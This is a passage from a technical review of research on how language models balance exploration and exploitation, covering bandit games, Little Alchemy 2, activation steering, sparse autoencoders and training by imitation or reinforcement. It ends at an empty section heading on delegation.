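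*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments in AI research, with tasks such as selecting training data. The tested model describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so the tested models' programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each run has 40 hours on one GPU, and the tested model may think and search the web between experiments without using up those hours.

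Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and their best attempt on each task was the baseline. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its final results were only 1.14 times as good as the experts', so most of its advantage was speed.

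The conflict with Akke and colleagues' findings is partly due to differences between the models tested. Akke and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5, and the two models that both they and Jaffe and Sherburn tested did poorly in Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments, with multipliers of 0.21 for GPT-5.4 and 0.09 for Kimi K2.5. OpenAI's older o1 mostly adjusted the settings of its first working solution, much as the bandit players settled on an early choice.

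A high multiplier can also come entirely from prior knowledge. Suppose only one of ten training recipes works. A researcher who knows nothing about them needs 5.5 tries on average to find it. A researcher who remembers the right recipe from a published paper needs one try, and is 5.5 times as efficient without exploring.

Akke and colleagues saw this happen with an eighth dataset, on perovskite materials. When the prompt named the chemicals, every model consistently proposed one of the three best of 192 candidates in its first batch, before seeing any results. Without the names, the models stopped doing so, and the researchers left the dataset out of their main analysis. The inquiry study found a similar effect with 26 real scientific formulas. Llama found 38.5% of them when the variables were labeled with meaningless letters, and all of them when it saw the usual symbols and their meanings.

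The *TasteVal* tasks are new, so a model could not recall a solution, but it could still know which methods usually work. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was missing from the existing literature. The more efficient runs mostly combined or adapted published methods. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a researcher who can predict an experiment's result does not have to run it, which leaves more computing time for experiments whose results are uncertain. Using the saved time for uncertain experiments would be directed exploration, but the multiplier also rises if the model uses its predictions only to skip bad ideas.

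Some of the models' behaviour does suggest that they collect information on purpose. When the researchers withheld the scores that normally guide the work in four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 and Opus 4.5 built their own test sets in almost every run. A test set is useful only for judging later experiments. The multipliers still fell by about half, although with only four tasks this drop is not statistically significant.

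The models were less careful about noise than the experts. The strongest experts began by repeating a training run to see how much its score varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different random seed. Without this check, a researcher can mistake irreducible noise for progress and design the next experiments around it.

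### Measuring what an experiment would teach

The missing measurement is expected information gain, which *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956. It is the average drop in uncertainty that an experiment would bring:

EIG(x) = H(beliefs now) − E[ H(beliefs after seeing the result of x) ],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose four reaction mechanisms are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. An experiment that separates two of them from the other two gains 1 bit. One that can only confirm or exclude a single mechanism gains 0.81 bits on average. A reaction that gives a high yield under all four gains nothing, though it may be the best choice for the final product.

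Researchers have begun to use this standard. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) has language models plan experiments to identify a reaction's mechanism and compares them with evenly spread experiments, Bayesian optimisation and an approximate calculation of information gain. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), a language model supplies predictions and a formula then selects the experiment with the highest expected gain. The best combination of model and formula extracted about 2.5 times as much information as the best model that chose experiments directly from a prompt. When measured by how quickly belief in the correct conclusion grew, one combination was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5. The advantage also varied between datasets and disappeared on one.

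Choosing an experiment only by its own expected gain can be short-sighted. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that an agent may first need to run an experiment with little immediate gain to learn more later. For example, building a test set may give the agent no information about which method is best until it uses the test set.

A high information gain would still not show why a model chose an experiment, because prior knowledge can lead to the same choice. An experimenter could stop a campaign halfway, replace the chemical names with neutral labels, and offer two candidates with the same predicted result but different expected information gains. The experimenter would tell the model that either one or ten rounds remain. The score should be the average of all results, not the best one, so that the model has no incentive to gamble in the last round.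 A directed explorer would favour the more informative candidate when ten rounds remain, but not when only one does. It should also lose this preference with ten rounds left if it is told that nobody will see the result until the campaign is over.

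## Evidence from inside the network

Two agents can make identical choices even if only one of them is exploring in a directed way. When two buttons have equally noisy rewards and the same average so far, a directed explorer works out which button's average is less certain and picks that button. An agent that names whichever button appears less often in its prompt will make the same choice.

Making one button noisier would distinguish these two agents, but an agent with a more elaborate habit might also pass that test. With an open-weight model, researchers can look for the calculation itself, because they can record and change the network's activations while it chooses. They usually look for a direction, a fixed pattern across thousands of activations that grows stronger when a property is present, such as a button being unfamiliar. A probe measures how strong the pattern is. In activation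 steering, researchers add the pattern to the activations or subtract it from them, then see how the output changes.

### What an internal signal has to do

Convincing evidence of a signal for reducible uncertainty must meet three requirements. A probe must be able to read the signal in games that weren't used to build it. The signal must differ from a count of tries and from a record of which option came up last. And changing the signal must change exploratory choices specifically.

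Buttons that differ in noise can again separate a signal for uncertainty from one for how rarely a button has been tried. An uncertainty signal should be stronger for a very noisy button that the model has tried often than for a steady one it has tried once, while a rarity signal should be stronger for the steady button. Reordering the same results would show whether the signal depends on how recently the model tried each button.

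If researchers strengthen the signal for B while the model has many choices left to make, the model should pick B more often. It should not misreport B's average, name buttons that don't exist, or choose more randomly between two equally familiar buttons. When the model has only one choice left to make, even a strong signal should hardly affect which button it picks.

The causal test is necessary because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that a probe could predict from a model's activations whether the model's answer to a medical question was correct. Steering the activations along directions that carried this information did not correct the wrong answers, and several versions of the steering lowered accuracy.

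A direction can also depend on the format of the prompt. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), steering cut a web agent's references to nonexistent page elements by up to 85%. The steering became much less effective when the researchers rewrote the list of possible actions as a numbered list, a change that should not disrupt a signal for uncertainty.

### A game of combining elements

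*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) is the best-known study of exploration inside a language model. It uses the video game Little Alchemy 2, in which the player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time to discover new ones, such as steam from water and fire. There are 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything.

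Five models played for 500 trials and received the rules, their current elements and their past attempts before each choice. OpenAI's o1 found 177 elements on average, DeepSeek-R1 85, GPT-4o 35, Llama 3.1 70B 25 and Llama 3.1 8B 9. The comparison group of 29,493 people averaged 42 elements within 500 trials.

The human figure probably understates what people could do in 500 trials. The players made about 4.7 million attempts, an average of 159 each, and 90% of them stopped before 500. Unless the human figure covers only those who kept playing, most of the people in it had far fewer attempts than the models.

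Pan and colleagues then used a regression to find out what influenced each player's choice of elements. One of its variables is uncertainty, which they define for an element e as

U(e) = √( log T / (t(e) + 1) ),

where T is the number of trials so far and t(e) is the number of times the player has used that element. This is much like the UCB bonus. At any given moment T is the same for every element, so the formula ranks elements purely by how little the player has used them.

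The other variable is empowerment, the value of an element for the further discoveries it makes possible. The element "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one, so "human" has much higher empowerment. The empowerment of a pair is

E(A + B) = P(A and B combine) × Σᵢ P(the result is i) × E(i).

The initial values come from a neural network in an earlier study of the human players. Each value then rises when its element is part of a successful new combination and falls slightly when the combination fails.

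Most models had empowerment weights near zero, well below the human level, so they chose mainly by uncertainty in this sense. The exception was o1, whose weights on both variables were higher than people's.

### What the two variables measure

The uncertainty variable, U, is a poor measure of what the player has left to learn. The same pair always gives the same result, so one attempt removes all uncertainty about that pair. Suppose one player has combined water with fire forty times, and another has combined water with forty different elements. Water has the same U for both, although the first player still has almost everything to learn about it. A new element also starts with the highest possible U, so a preference for new elements would look like a preference for uncertain ones.

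Noise may also affect the weight on uncertainty, because that weight rose with the sampling temperature while the weight on empowerment did not. At low temperatures, the models often repeated old combinations. A player who keeps choosing the same few elements favors those with the lowest U, which lowers the weight. Randomness reduces this repetition, so the weight rises toward zero even if the player has no interest in unfamiliar elements. Noise could not raise it above zero, so a clearly positive weight needs another explanation, such as the preference for recent additions.

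Empowerment is not an information bonus either. A player who knew every recipe would have nothing to learn, but would still want to make "human" early because many other elements require it. That player would have a high weight on empowerment.

Little Alchemy 2 is a popular game whose recipes are widely available online, so o1 may have seen them in training. Recalling even some of them would raise both its score and its weight on empowerment. Prior knowledge had a similar effect in the perovskite experiments, where models proposed top candidates before seeing any results. GPT-4o probably saw the same recipes and still found only 35 elements, so exposure alone isn't enough for a high score. But o1 may have been better at recalling a recipe and checking it against its current elements. It also repeated fewer old combinations, which would help whether it was remembering recipes or guessing them.

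Researchers could test this by writing a new game with equally sensible but unpublished recipes. Replacing the names with meaningless symbols would be a worse test, because it would stop the model from using common sense as well as memorized recipes.

### Sparse autoencoders

Pan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the two variables inside Llama 3.1 70B. A single activation in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that represents the activations with new units, only a few of which should be active at once. Ideally, each unit responds to one recognisable property.

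The autoencoder takes a list of activations x and computes its units z and a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(W·x + b), x̂ = V·z + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W, V, b and c are numbers that training adjusts to make x̂ close to x while keeping the total activity of the units low. Researchers usually give the autoencoder many more units than the original list has numbers, so that each property can have its own unit. Pan and colleagues used 8,192 units for 8,192 activations and set the penalty on activity very low, because a higher penalty made the reconstruction much worse. With so little pressure toward sparseness, one unit could easily still combine several properties.

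In each layer, they looked for the unit that correlated most strongly with each variable and the unit that best predicted whether the model would choose an element. The table shows which layers had the strongest relationships.

| Model | Uncertainty | Choice | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (80 layers) | 2 | 1 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 7 | 15 | 22 |

In the larger model, the correlation was 0.73 for uncertainty and 0.55 for empowerment. Pan and colleagues conclude that the model thinks "too fast" because it decides in the early layers, before it has processed empowerment.

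The peak for uncertainty in layer 2 might simply reflect how often words repeat in the prompt. The prompt lists past attempts, so an element's name appears more often the more the model has used it. A unit that responds to repeated words would correlate strongly with U without representing anything about what the model knows. A control prompt could test this by mentioning the names just as often in a passage unrelated to the attempts.

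The order of the layers also doesn't show when the model makes its choice. All 80 layers run before the model produces its next token, so information in layer 72 can still affect the choice. A unit in layer 1 could predict choices just because the model tends to choose certain elements, such as water. To find when the choice is made, researchers could copy activations from one game into another, one layer at a time, and check which layers change the choice.

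If the account is right, written reasoning should help, because a word produced by the late layers becomes input to the early layers at the next step. DeepSeek-R1 did write much longer reasoning than GPT-4o and found more elements. But the measurements inside the network cover only the two Llama models, so they don't show whether reasoning models overcome this particular problem.

### Removing a unit

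Pan and colleagues also tested for causal effects by setting individual units to zero. In the 70B model, removing the empowerment unit lowered the weight on empowerment further. Removing the uncertainty unit made most of the model's moves invalid, leaving too few valid ones for the regression. They take this as evidence that the two units control the two strategies.

The uncertainty result shows only that the model needed the unit to play at all. If an agent stops exploring because it can no longer name two elements it has, the damage is not specific to exploration. Strengthening the units did not improve performance either.

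The evidence from the 8B model is somewhat better. When Pan and colleagues removed its uncertainty unit, the model still made enough valid moves for the regression, and the weight on uncertainty fell substantially. The model also found far fewer elements, so the unit may have helped it follow its history in general. Removing the empowerment unit had little effect. To show that removing the uncertainty unit had a specific effect, an experimenter would need to remove an equally active but unrelated unit and find that the model still preferred unfamiliar elements.

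### Steering a model toward indecision

An earlier experiment came closer to changing exploration without breaking the model. In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) had the open model Mixtral-8x7B choose between two buttons whose rewards had a standard deviation of 10. The model usually settled on one button within a few rounds, even when their average rewards differed by only 2 points. Raising the sampling temperature barely changed this before the model stopped producing valid answers.

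To build a steering direction, they first measured how undecided the model was at each point in its games. They sampled 25 responses to the same prompt and calculated the entropy h of the choices. An even split gives 0.69, a 90/10 split gives 0.33, and complete agreement gives 0. The direction u is a weighted average of the activations,

u = (1/Z) Σ h·(z − z̄),

where z is the list of activations just before the response, z̄ is its average over that game, and Z is the sum of all the entropies. Rounds in which the model was undecided therefore count the most. During new games, the researchers added a multiple of u to the activations at each token the model wrote.

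The steered model switched buttons more and committed later. A shuffled version of u, with the same numbers in a different order, had no effect, so disturbance alone did not cause the result. Directions from the middle layers worked best. A direction built from the button game also worked when the prompt described slot machines, and vice versa. Rahn and colleagues conclude that the model has an explicit representation of uncertainty about its decisions.

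Uncertainty about which button to choose is different from a lack of information about a particular button. If two buttons have equal averages, a model can be uncertain which to choose even when it has plenty of data on both. Entropy was also highest in early rounds and fell quickly, so u may partly represent that few rounds have been played. Adding u could then make the model respond as if the game had just begun.

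The effect on choices could also come from random exploration, since more noise would make the model switch buttons more often. As with the behavioural tests, games in which the unfamiliar button leads would help separate noise from an information bonus.

The steered model's written thoughts are ambiguous. The model used words such as "uncertainty" and "tests" more often, which suggests information seeking, but also "variance" and "volatile", which could refer to irreducible noise.

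In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked five small models to list as many animals as possible. They counted a switch whenever the next animal belonged to a different category, such as a sea animal after a farm animal. They found a direction in the activations that affects how often a model switches. In Gemma-2-9B, adding this direction raised the switching rate from 0.29 to 0.70, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.07. The researchers compared these effects with those of random directions of the same size.

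Leckie and colleagues describe switching as exploration, but the model isn't learning the value of anything when it switches from cow to shark. The steering also had side effects. In one sample with the direction subtracted, the model kept repeating cow, goat and pig, although the prompt asked for different animals. The researchers leave open whether the direction affects other kinds of search, and a bandit game would be a natural next test.

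*The Value Axis* (2026) examines directions inside the network for a model's confidence that it is on the right track. It also discusses earlier work in which a single feature controlled how uncertain a model sounded. However, a model can sound unsure of a fact without knowing which action would reveal it.

### How much evidence stands behind a belief

The closest test of a signal for reducible uncertainty comes from a task with no choices. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models evidence about a coin that may be biased. After one head in two tosses, or twenty in forty, an ideal observer who began with no expectations puts the chance of heads at 50%. One more head raises this to 60% in the first case but only 51% in the second. The two 50% beliefs differ in weight, meaning the number of new observations each is worth.

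To measure weight, the researchers add new tosses and compare how much the old and new evidence affect the model's answer:

weight = number of new tosses × (effect of old evidence / effect of new evidence).

If the old evidence has four times the effect of sixteen new tosses, its weight is 64. For an ideal observer, the weight equals the number of tosses already seen, whether the prompt lists them one by one or gives only the totals.

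Nine open models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters did not behave this way when they answered directly. They treated 64 tosses as if there had been 20 to 53 when the prompt listed each toss, and 9 to 151 when it gave totals. Larger models came no closer to 64.

Li and colleagues then tried to change the weight by taking the difference in activations between records of 64 and 8 tosses and adding it to the short record's activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the weight stayed between 3 and 5, compared with 17 for the real long record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it stayed between 2 and 3, compared with 21. Copying activations from the end of a long record into a short one did not transfer the weight either.

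They propose that the models re-read the text each time they answer instead of keeping a running count of evidence. Their evidence is that when they blocked later parts of Llama's computation from reading the first 48 of 64 tosses, the belief kept only 29% of its weight, even though the model had access to those 48 while processing the last 16.

These results are fairly good evidence against a simple, stored signal for the amount of evidence, at least in those two models. They don't rule out a signal that is spread across many positions or is more complicated. Directed exploration doesn't need a stored signal, since UCB can recalculate its bonus from the record in every round. But if a model's estimate of how much evidence the record contains is wrong, its information bonus will be wrong too, and may change when a summary replaces the list.

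Writing out the reasoning largely removed the problem. When three of the open models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the counts and gave 64 tosses a weight of between 58 and 67, whether the tosses were shown as a list or as totals. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both formats a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave totals 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a list.

The open models' answers followed the written count even when it was wrong, so the signal that drives a reasoning model's choices may be in its text. In a bandit game, an experimenter could pause the model after it writes its counts, change "tried 3 times" to "tried 30 times" for one button, and let it continue. If the model then picks that button less often when many choices remain, but not when only one remains, its exploration depends on how much evidence its text reports for that button.

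## What training experiments show

Unlike measurements inside a finished network, training experiments can show how a network came to choose as it does, because the researcher controls what it learns from. They also address a basic doubt about whether language models could learn directed exploration from text at all.

### The argument from passive learning

Binz and Schulz doubt that training on text alone could teach a model directed exploration. People learn by asking questions and acting on the world, whereas a language model receives text and predicts the next word. They argue that the model gets no practice in seeking information, because it never chooses what to read and never benefits from having found something out. They were therefore not surprised that GPT-3 ignored the horizon, and they recommended letting models interact with the world instead of only giving them more text.

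Predicting text may even teach the opposite of exploration. In a 2022 preprint of their article, Binz and Schulz reported that GPT-3 strongly preferred the slot machine with more results in its prompt, even when it had no reason to. They suggest that this came partly from its training, since a phrase that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again. (The preference also makes it unlikely that GPT-3 had the constant information bonus that their horizon test could not rule out.)

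### Text as a record of experiments

The main reply is that text contains many records of people exploring. A scientific paper describes what the researchers changed and what happened, and a programmer's forum post describes which fixes failed. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone who only reads a paper still gets data from an experiment.

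Researchers tested whether a network can learn to experiment by imitation alone. An expert program played games with five variables, A to E, some of which affected others. It first changed each variable once to see what happened, then used the results to raise a target variable. The network learned to predict the expert's actions in games where D never affected E. The researchers then let the network act for itself in games where E depended mainly on D, a link it could discover only from its own experiments. It still earned close to the maximum reward.

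In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to test each of those five once and not test the others, even for combinations of variables it had never seen together in training.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt included four worked examples, which covered only two of these properties. Chinchilla could apply the strategy to the third property only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

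These results refute the strong claim that a passive learner can never learn to experiment. But they don't address the explore–exploit dilemma, because every game had a separate phase for experiments with no reward to give up, so the network learned how to run a test without having to judge whether it was worth forgoing reward. Lampinen and colleagues expect models trained by acting to develop more robust strategies.

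### Exploration from predicting the right answer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on records from five-armed bandits. Each record listed the arms chosen and the rewards received, and the network had to predict which arm was best. Its training included no reward for exploring. In new games that began with an empty record, the network drew each choice at random from its predicted probabilities, and its regret was about as low as that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

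The reason is easiest to see with options A and B from the earlier example, where A always pays 0.6 and B always pays either 1 or 0. Suppose a record contains only tries of A. In half of the training games with that record the right answer is B, and in the other half it is A. The training score for a correct answer a* is

loss = −log P(a* | record),

and its average is lowest when the network gives each arm exactly the probability that it is the best one. Here that means 50% for B. Thompson sampling also picks each arm with the probability that it is best, so a network that draws its choices from these predictions behaves in the same way. Once it has tried B, the record settles the question and the exploration stops.

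This kind of exploration depends on random sampling. Suppose B is the good type only 40% of the time. With six choices left, trying B first earns 4.2 on average, while staying with A earns 3.6. A network that samples from its predictions tries B 40% of the time, but at temperature zero it always picks A. If language models had learned to explore this way, the many experiments run at temperature zero would not have shown it.

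Like Thompson sampling's choices, the network's choices don't depend on the horizon, because the right answer in training is the arm with the highest average, however many choices remain.

### What the proof assumes

Lee and colleagues prove that their network matches Thompson sampling if it fits its training data perfectly, the data cover the situations in which it will be used, and someone supplies the right answers. The choices in the records must also depend only on what the record shows, not on hidden knowledge of which arm is best. Their guarantee on regret weakens as the new games become less like the training games. If some kind of game is up to 100 times as common in use as in training, the limit on regret is 100 times as high, and there is no guarantee for games that never occurred in training.

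Some of these conditions can be relaxed. The method still worked well in a navigation task when another trained agent, rather than a perfect one, supplied the answers. But a perfect fit is unrealistic. Chen and colleagues found that their transformers' choices changed when the record was altered in ways that would not affect Thompson sampling.

Ordinary text is likely to violate the condition about hidden knowledge. A cook who records making the same soup forty times may have learned from a teacher that it is the best recipe. A network trained on many such records will learn that frequent choices are usually good ones. Lee and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a second network on records containing many expert choices. The network behaved like a rule that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, whereas UCB adds a bonus. GPT-3's tendency to choose the machine it had seen more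 often could have the same cause, though nobody has tested this.

The proof therefore shows that training a network to predict the next action can produce exploration, but it doesn't show that training on internet text does. The outcome depends on whose actions the network learns to predict. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) makes this explicit with a general framework in which a network imitates an expert. Lee and colleagues' method is the special case where the expert always knows the best action.

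### Training on UCB's choices

The simplest intervention on an existing language model is to show it games played by a good algorithm. In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to predict UCB's next choice in 50 recorded games, each hundreds of rounds long. They compared the trained model with many other combinations of model and prompt on 16 bandit tasks with 5 or 20 arms. They scored each combination by its win rate, the share of all its comparisons in which it earned significantly more reward than its opponent.

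Training raised Flash's win rate from 27.7% to 65.6%. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro reached at most 60.0% without training, and UCB itself reached 90.6%. Putting five of UCB's games in the prompt, without changing the weights, helped Flash but made Pro worse.

The benefit of training partly carried over to harder games. After learning from easy games with 5 arms, Flash had a win rate of 48.4% on hard games with 20 arms, compared with 34.0% for an untrained Flash that received a summary of its results. The gain depended heavily on the format of the game records. When the training games used a condensed history instead of the full list of choices and rewards, the trained model's win rate was 28.3%, no better than without training.

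In a film recommendation task, where the reward depends on the user, the trained Flash reached 89.3%, close to the 96.4% of a UCB algorithm designed for such tasks. This is the study's most impressive figure, but it is weaker evidence of learning to explore, because in that condition the software calculated an estimated rating and an uncertainty bonus for every film. The model only had to add the two numbers and pick the highest total. Without this help, the trained model reached 28.6%.

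### The gap between knowing and doing

A model can know the UCB algorithm and still not follow it, which is a reason to train it on UCB's choices. Schmied and colleagues found that Gemma2 27B calculated the UCB values correctly but then usually picked the best of the arms it had already tried. They call this the knowing-doing gap. They also describe two other failures, greediness and frequency bias, which is the habit of repeating whichever action appears most often in the record.

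The experiments measured greediness by counting how many arms a model tried at least once. In games with ten arms and 50 rounds, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma2 tried 40% of the arms on average, and the two larger versions tried 65%. With twenty arms, even the larger versions tried only 45%. The models did nearly all of this exploration in the first ten rounds and hardly ever tried a new arm after that. Without written reasoning, all three tried about a quarter of the arms in the ten-arm games.

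Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat reasoning and choices that led to higher rewards. After 30,000 updates, the smallest model had lower regret and tried 12% more of the arms. Its frequency bias also weakened. When the record repeated an action up to ten times, the model chose the most frequent action 35% of the time, down from 70%, but it still chose that action often after many repetitions.

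Giving the model an extra reward of 1 during training each time it tried a new arm had a larger effect, raising the share of arms tried from about 50% to 70%. But this teaches something narrower than directed exploration. The model earns the extra point even if it tries the arm on the last round or already knows the arm's average, so the best strategy is to try every arm once.

Imitation worked even better. After training on 32,000 games played by UCB, Gemma2 had about the same regret as UCB, whether or not the training examples included the written calculations. The model therefore doesn't need to write out the formula to choose as UCB does. The reinforcement learning experiments used only the two smaller models, so these results don't show how far training would close the knowing-doing gap in the 27-billion-parameter model.

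### More reward, greedier choices

A model can have lower regret after training even though it explores less. *When Greedy Wins* compared several ways of training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on five-armed bandits. One version used reinforcement learning with the ordinary rewards. Another earned a point whenever it chose the same arm as UCB, and a third learned to imitate written UCB calculations. Training games lasted 50 rounds, and the 64 test games lasted 300. The last column of the table gives the rate of suffix failures, counted from round 150.

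| Player | Average reward | Rounds with the best arm | Rounds with the best-looking arm | Best arm abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Trained on ordinary rewards | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Trained on written UCB calculations | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| Trained to match UCB's choices | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 4.7% |
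| Greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 25.0% |

The model trained to match UCB earned slightly more than UCB, but it abandoned the best arm in six games, while UCB did so in three and the untrained model in none. Chance could easily explain the difference between six and three, but a difference as large as six versus none would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. However, the untrained model may have avoided abandoning the best arm only because its choices were noisy, since it picked the best-looking arm in just two thirds of rounds.

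The trained model's written reasoning shows what it had learned. In 98% of cases it used a formula close to UCB's but with one important change:

UCB: Q(k) + C·√( log t / n(k) )

Learned version: Q(k) + C·√( log(n(k) + 1) / n(k) )

Here t is the number of rounds so far. In UCB, the bonus for a neglected arm grows with t, so UCB eventually tries it again. In the learned version, the bonus stays the same until the model picks the arm again.

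Suppose that after 50 rounds one arm has an average of 0.5 from 48 tries and another has an average of 0 from two. With C = 0.5, the value in the study, UCB gives the first arm a score of 0.64 and the second 0.70, so it returns to the second arm. The learned formula gives them 0.64 and 0.37, and the second arm's score will stay at 0.37 for the rest of the game. The model will probably never try that arm again, even if its two results were bad luck.

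*When Greedy Wins* attributes this to the training signal. UCB picks the best-looking arm in 83% of the first 50 rounds, so a model can earn most of the reward for matching UCB by being greedy. The few rounds in which UCB explores contribute little reward, so training does little to teach the model what distinguishes them.

### Training agents to look around first

*Look Before You Leap* found a similar loss of exploration outside bandit games. It tested agents in three text environments that simulate a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. For each environment, the researchers listed checkpoints, such as rooms, objects and possible actions, that a thorough explorer should discover. They gave each agent up to 100 steps to explore and gather useful information, with no other task, and measured coverage as the share of checkpoints it found.

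After reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks, the average share of checkpoints that Qwen3-4B found fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. Qwen2.5-7B's share fell from 22.2% to 12.6%, partly because the trained model stopped after about 10 steps, while the original continued for 37 to 63.

This seems to conflict with Schmied and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning increased exploration. The results probably differ because the training tasks rewarded exploration to different degrees. In the bandit games, the best arm changed from game to game, and a model that tried only four arms in ten often missed it. In a simulated household, a model can learn during training where objects usually are and then finish most tasks without looking around.

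The researchers then added exploration to the training. For every five attempts at a task, the model made one attempt at pure exploration and was rewarded for its coverage. The table shows the average share of tasks completed, with and without a chance to explore before seeing the task.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, direct | Qwen2.5-7B, explores first | Qwen3-4B, direct | Qwen3-4B, explores first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
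| None | 24.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 39.0% | 43.1% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Tasks and exploration | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploring first helped only the models that had been trained to explore. The others collected incomplete or repetitive notes, which slightly lowered their success. A model trained to explore also did better than one trained only on tasks when it had to start a task immediately. In its failed attempts, 7.5% of its actions were aimed at gathering information, compared with 1.0% for the other model, and it repeated actions much less often.

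This last result is the closest the study comes to directed exploration, because the agent looked for information without being told to while it had a task to finish. The coverage reward itself trains a simpler behavior. An agent could do well by always sweeping through every room, because the reward counts every checkpoint equally, whether or not the information is useful later, and the separate exploration phase uses none of the task's steps.

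### Learning to explore or copying an algorithm

A model that has copied one algorithm will explore well wherever that algorithm does, but a model that has learned to explore should also cope when the situation changes in ways the algorithm does not allow for. The training studies include several tests of transfer, which can help distinguish between the two.

| Study | What changed after training | Result |
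|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues | Causal links that never occurred in training | Close to the maximum reward |
| Lee and colleagues | New levels of noise in the rewards | Regret stayed low |
| Nie and colleagues | 20 arms instead of 5, with smaller differences between them | Better than the untrained model, by a moderate margin |
| *When Greedy Wins* | 300 rounds instead of 50, and a different type of reward | Good on average, with some severe failures |
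| *Look Before You Leap* | Moved objects, new preconditions for actions, distracting objects | Smaller losses than with task training alone |

*When Greedy Wins* reports a failure typical of copying. One model had learned to write out UCB calculations from games in which every reward was 0 or 1. In games with negative rewards, it often got the arithmetic wrong and then made choices that didn't follow from its results. Another model, trained only to match UCB's choices, had developed its own way of doing so and remained reliable.

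The best evidence against simple copying comes from Lee and colleagues. They trained a network on games played by a version of Thompson sampling that treated the arms as unrelated, although the arms' rewards followed a common pattern. The network learned the pattern and explored almost as efficiently as an algorithm that knew it in advance, and much better than the algorithm that had played the training games. However, its training data also included the right answers.

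None of these tests varies the value of information while keeping everything else the same. A game can last 300 rounds, but the example prompt in *When Greedy Wins* doesn't include the number of rounds remaining, so the model has no way to explore more in a longer game. A perfect copy of UCB would pass most of the tests in the table and still try an option that is about to disappear, when learning about it is no longer useful.

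A better experiment would train two copies of a model on games whose prompts state their length, from one round to fifty. The first copy would learn by reinforcement and the second by imitating UCB. Only the first would benefit from taking the length into account. The researchers would then introduce options that disappear after one try, which neither copy had seen in training. If the first copy avoided these options but still tried unfamiliar ones that remained available, it would have learned something more general than a formula.

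### Models that also learn by acting

The argument from passive learning was about models like GPT-3, which learned only from text. The leading models of 2026 also go through long reinforcement training in which they write and run code, use tools and complete tasks over many steps. This gives them the practice that Binz and Schulz said was missing, so findings about GPT-3 may not apply to them.

Training a model to act does not guarantee that it will explore, as the fall in the two Qwen models' coverage shows. But some models with this kind of training explore thoroughly when asked. In *Look Before You Leap*, Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of the checkpoints and GPT-4.1 found 49.3%. The researchers then gave each model's notes to an untrained Qwen3-4B, whose success rate rose by 8.6 percentage points with Claude's notes and by 2.0 with GPT-4.1's.

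Claude Opus 4.5 differs from the other models in size, training data and how it practised acting, so we can't tell from this comparison what made it a better explorer. Its developer could find out by saving copies of a model after each stage of training and testing each copy on the same pairs of long and short games. If the preference for unfamiliar options in long games first appeared after the reinforcement stage, practice at acting would be the likely source. If the preference was already there after training on text, the argument from passive learning would be wrong even for the models it was meant to describe.

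## Consequences for models that decide on their own

Weak exploration does little harm when a model makes a decision only once, but the loss grows each time it repeats the decision. In the example with options A and B, an agent that never tries B loses an average of 0.2 per choice, or 200 over a thousand choices.

Good prior knowledge reduces this loss. If q is the probability that B is the good type, trying B first beats always taking A only when more than 1.5(1 − q)/q choices remain. That means at least 2 choices at q = 0.5, 29 at q = 0.05, and 149 at q = 0.01. A model that correctly believes B is almost certainly bad can therefore ignore B in most situations.

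Noise also matters because when results never vary, trying each option once shows which is best, and many models do this. The risk is greatest when a decision repeats many times, the feedback is noisy, and a plausible first answer may be wrong.

### Choosing whom to delegate to

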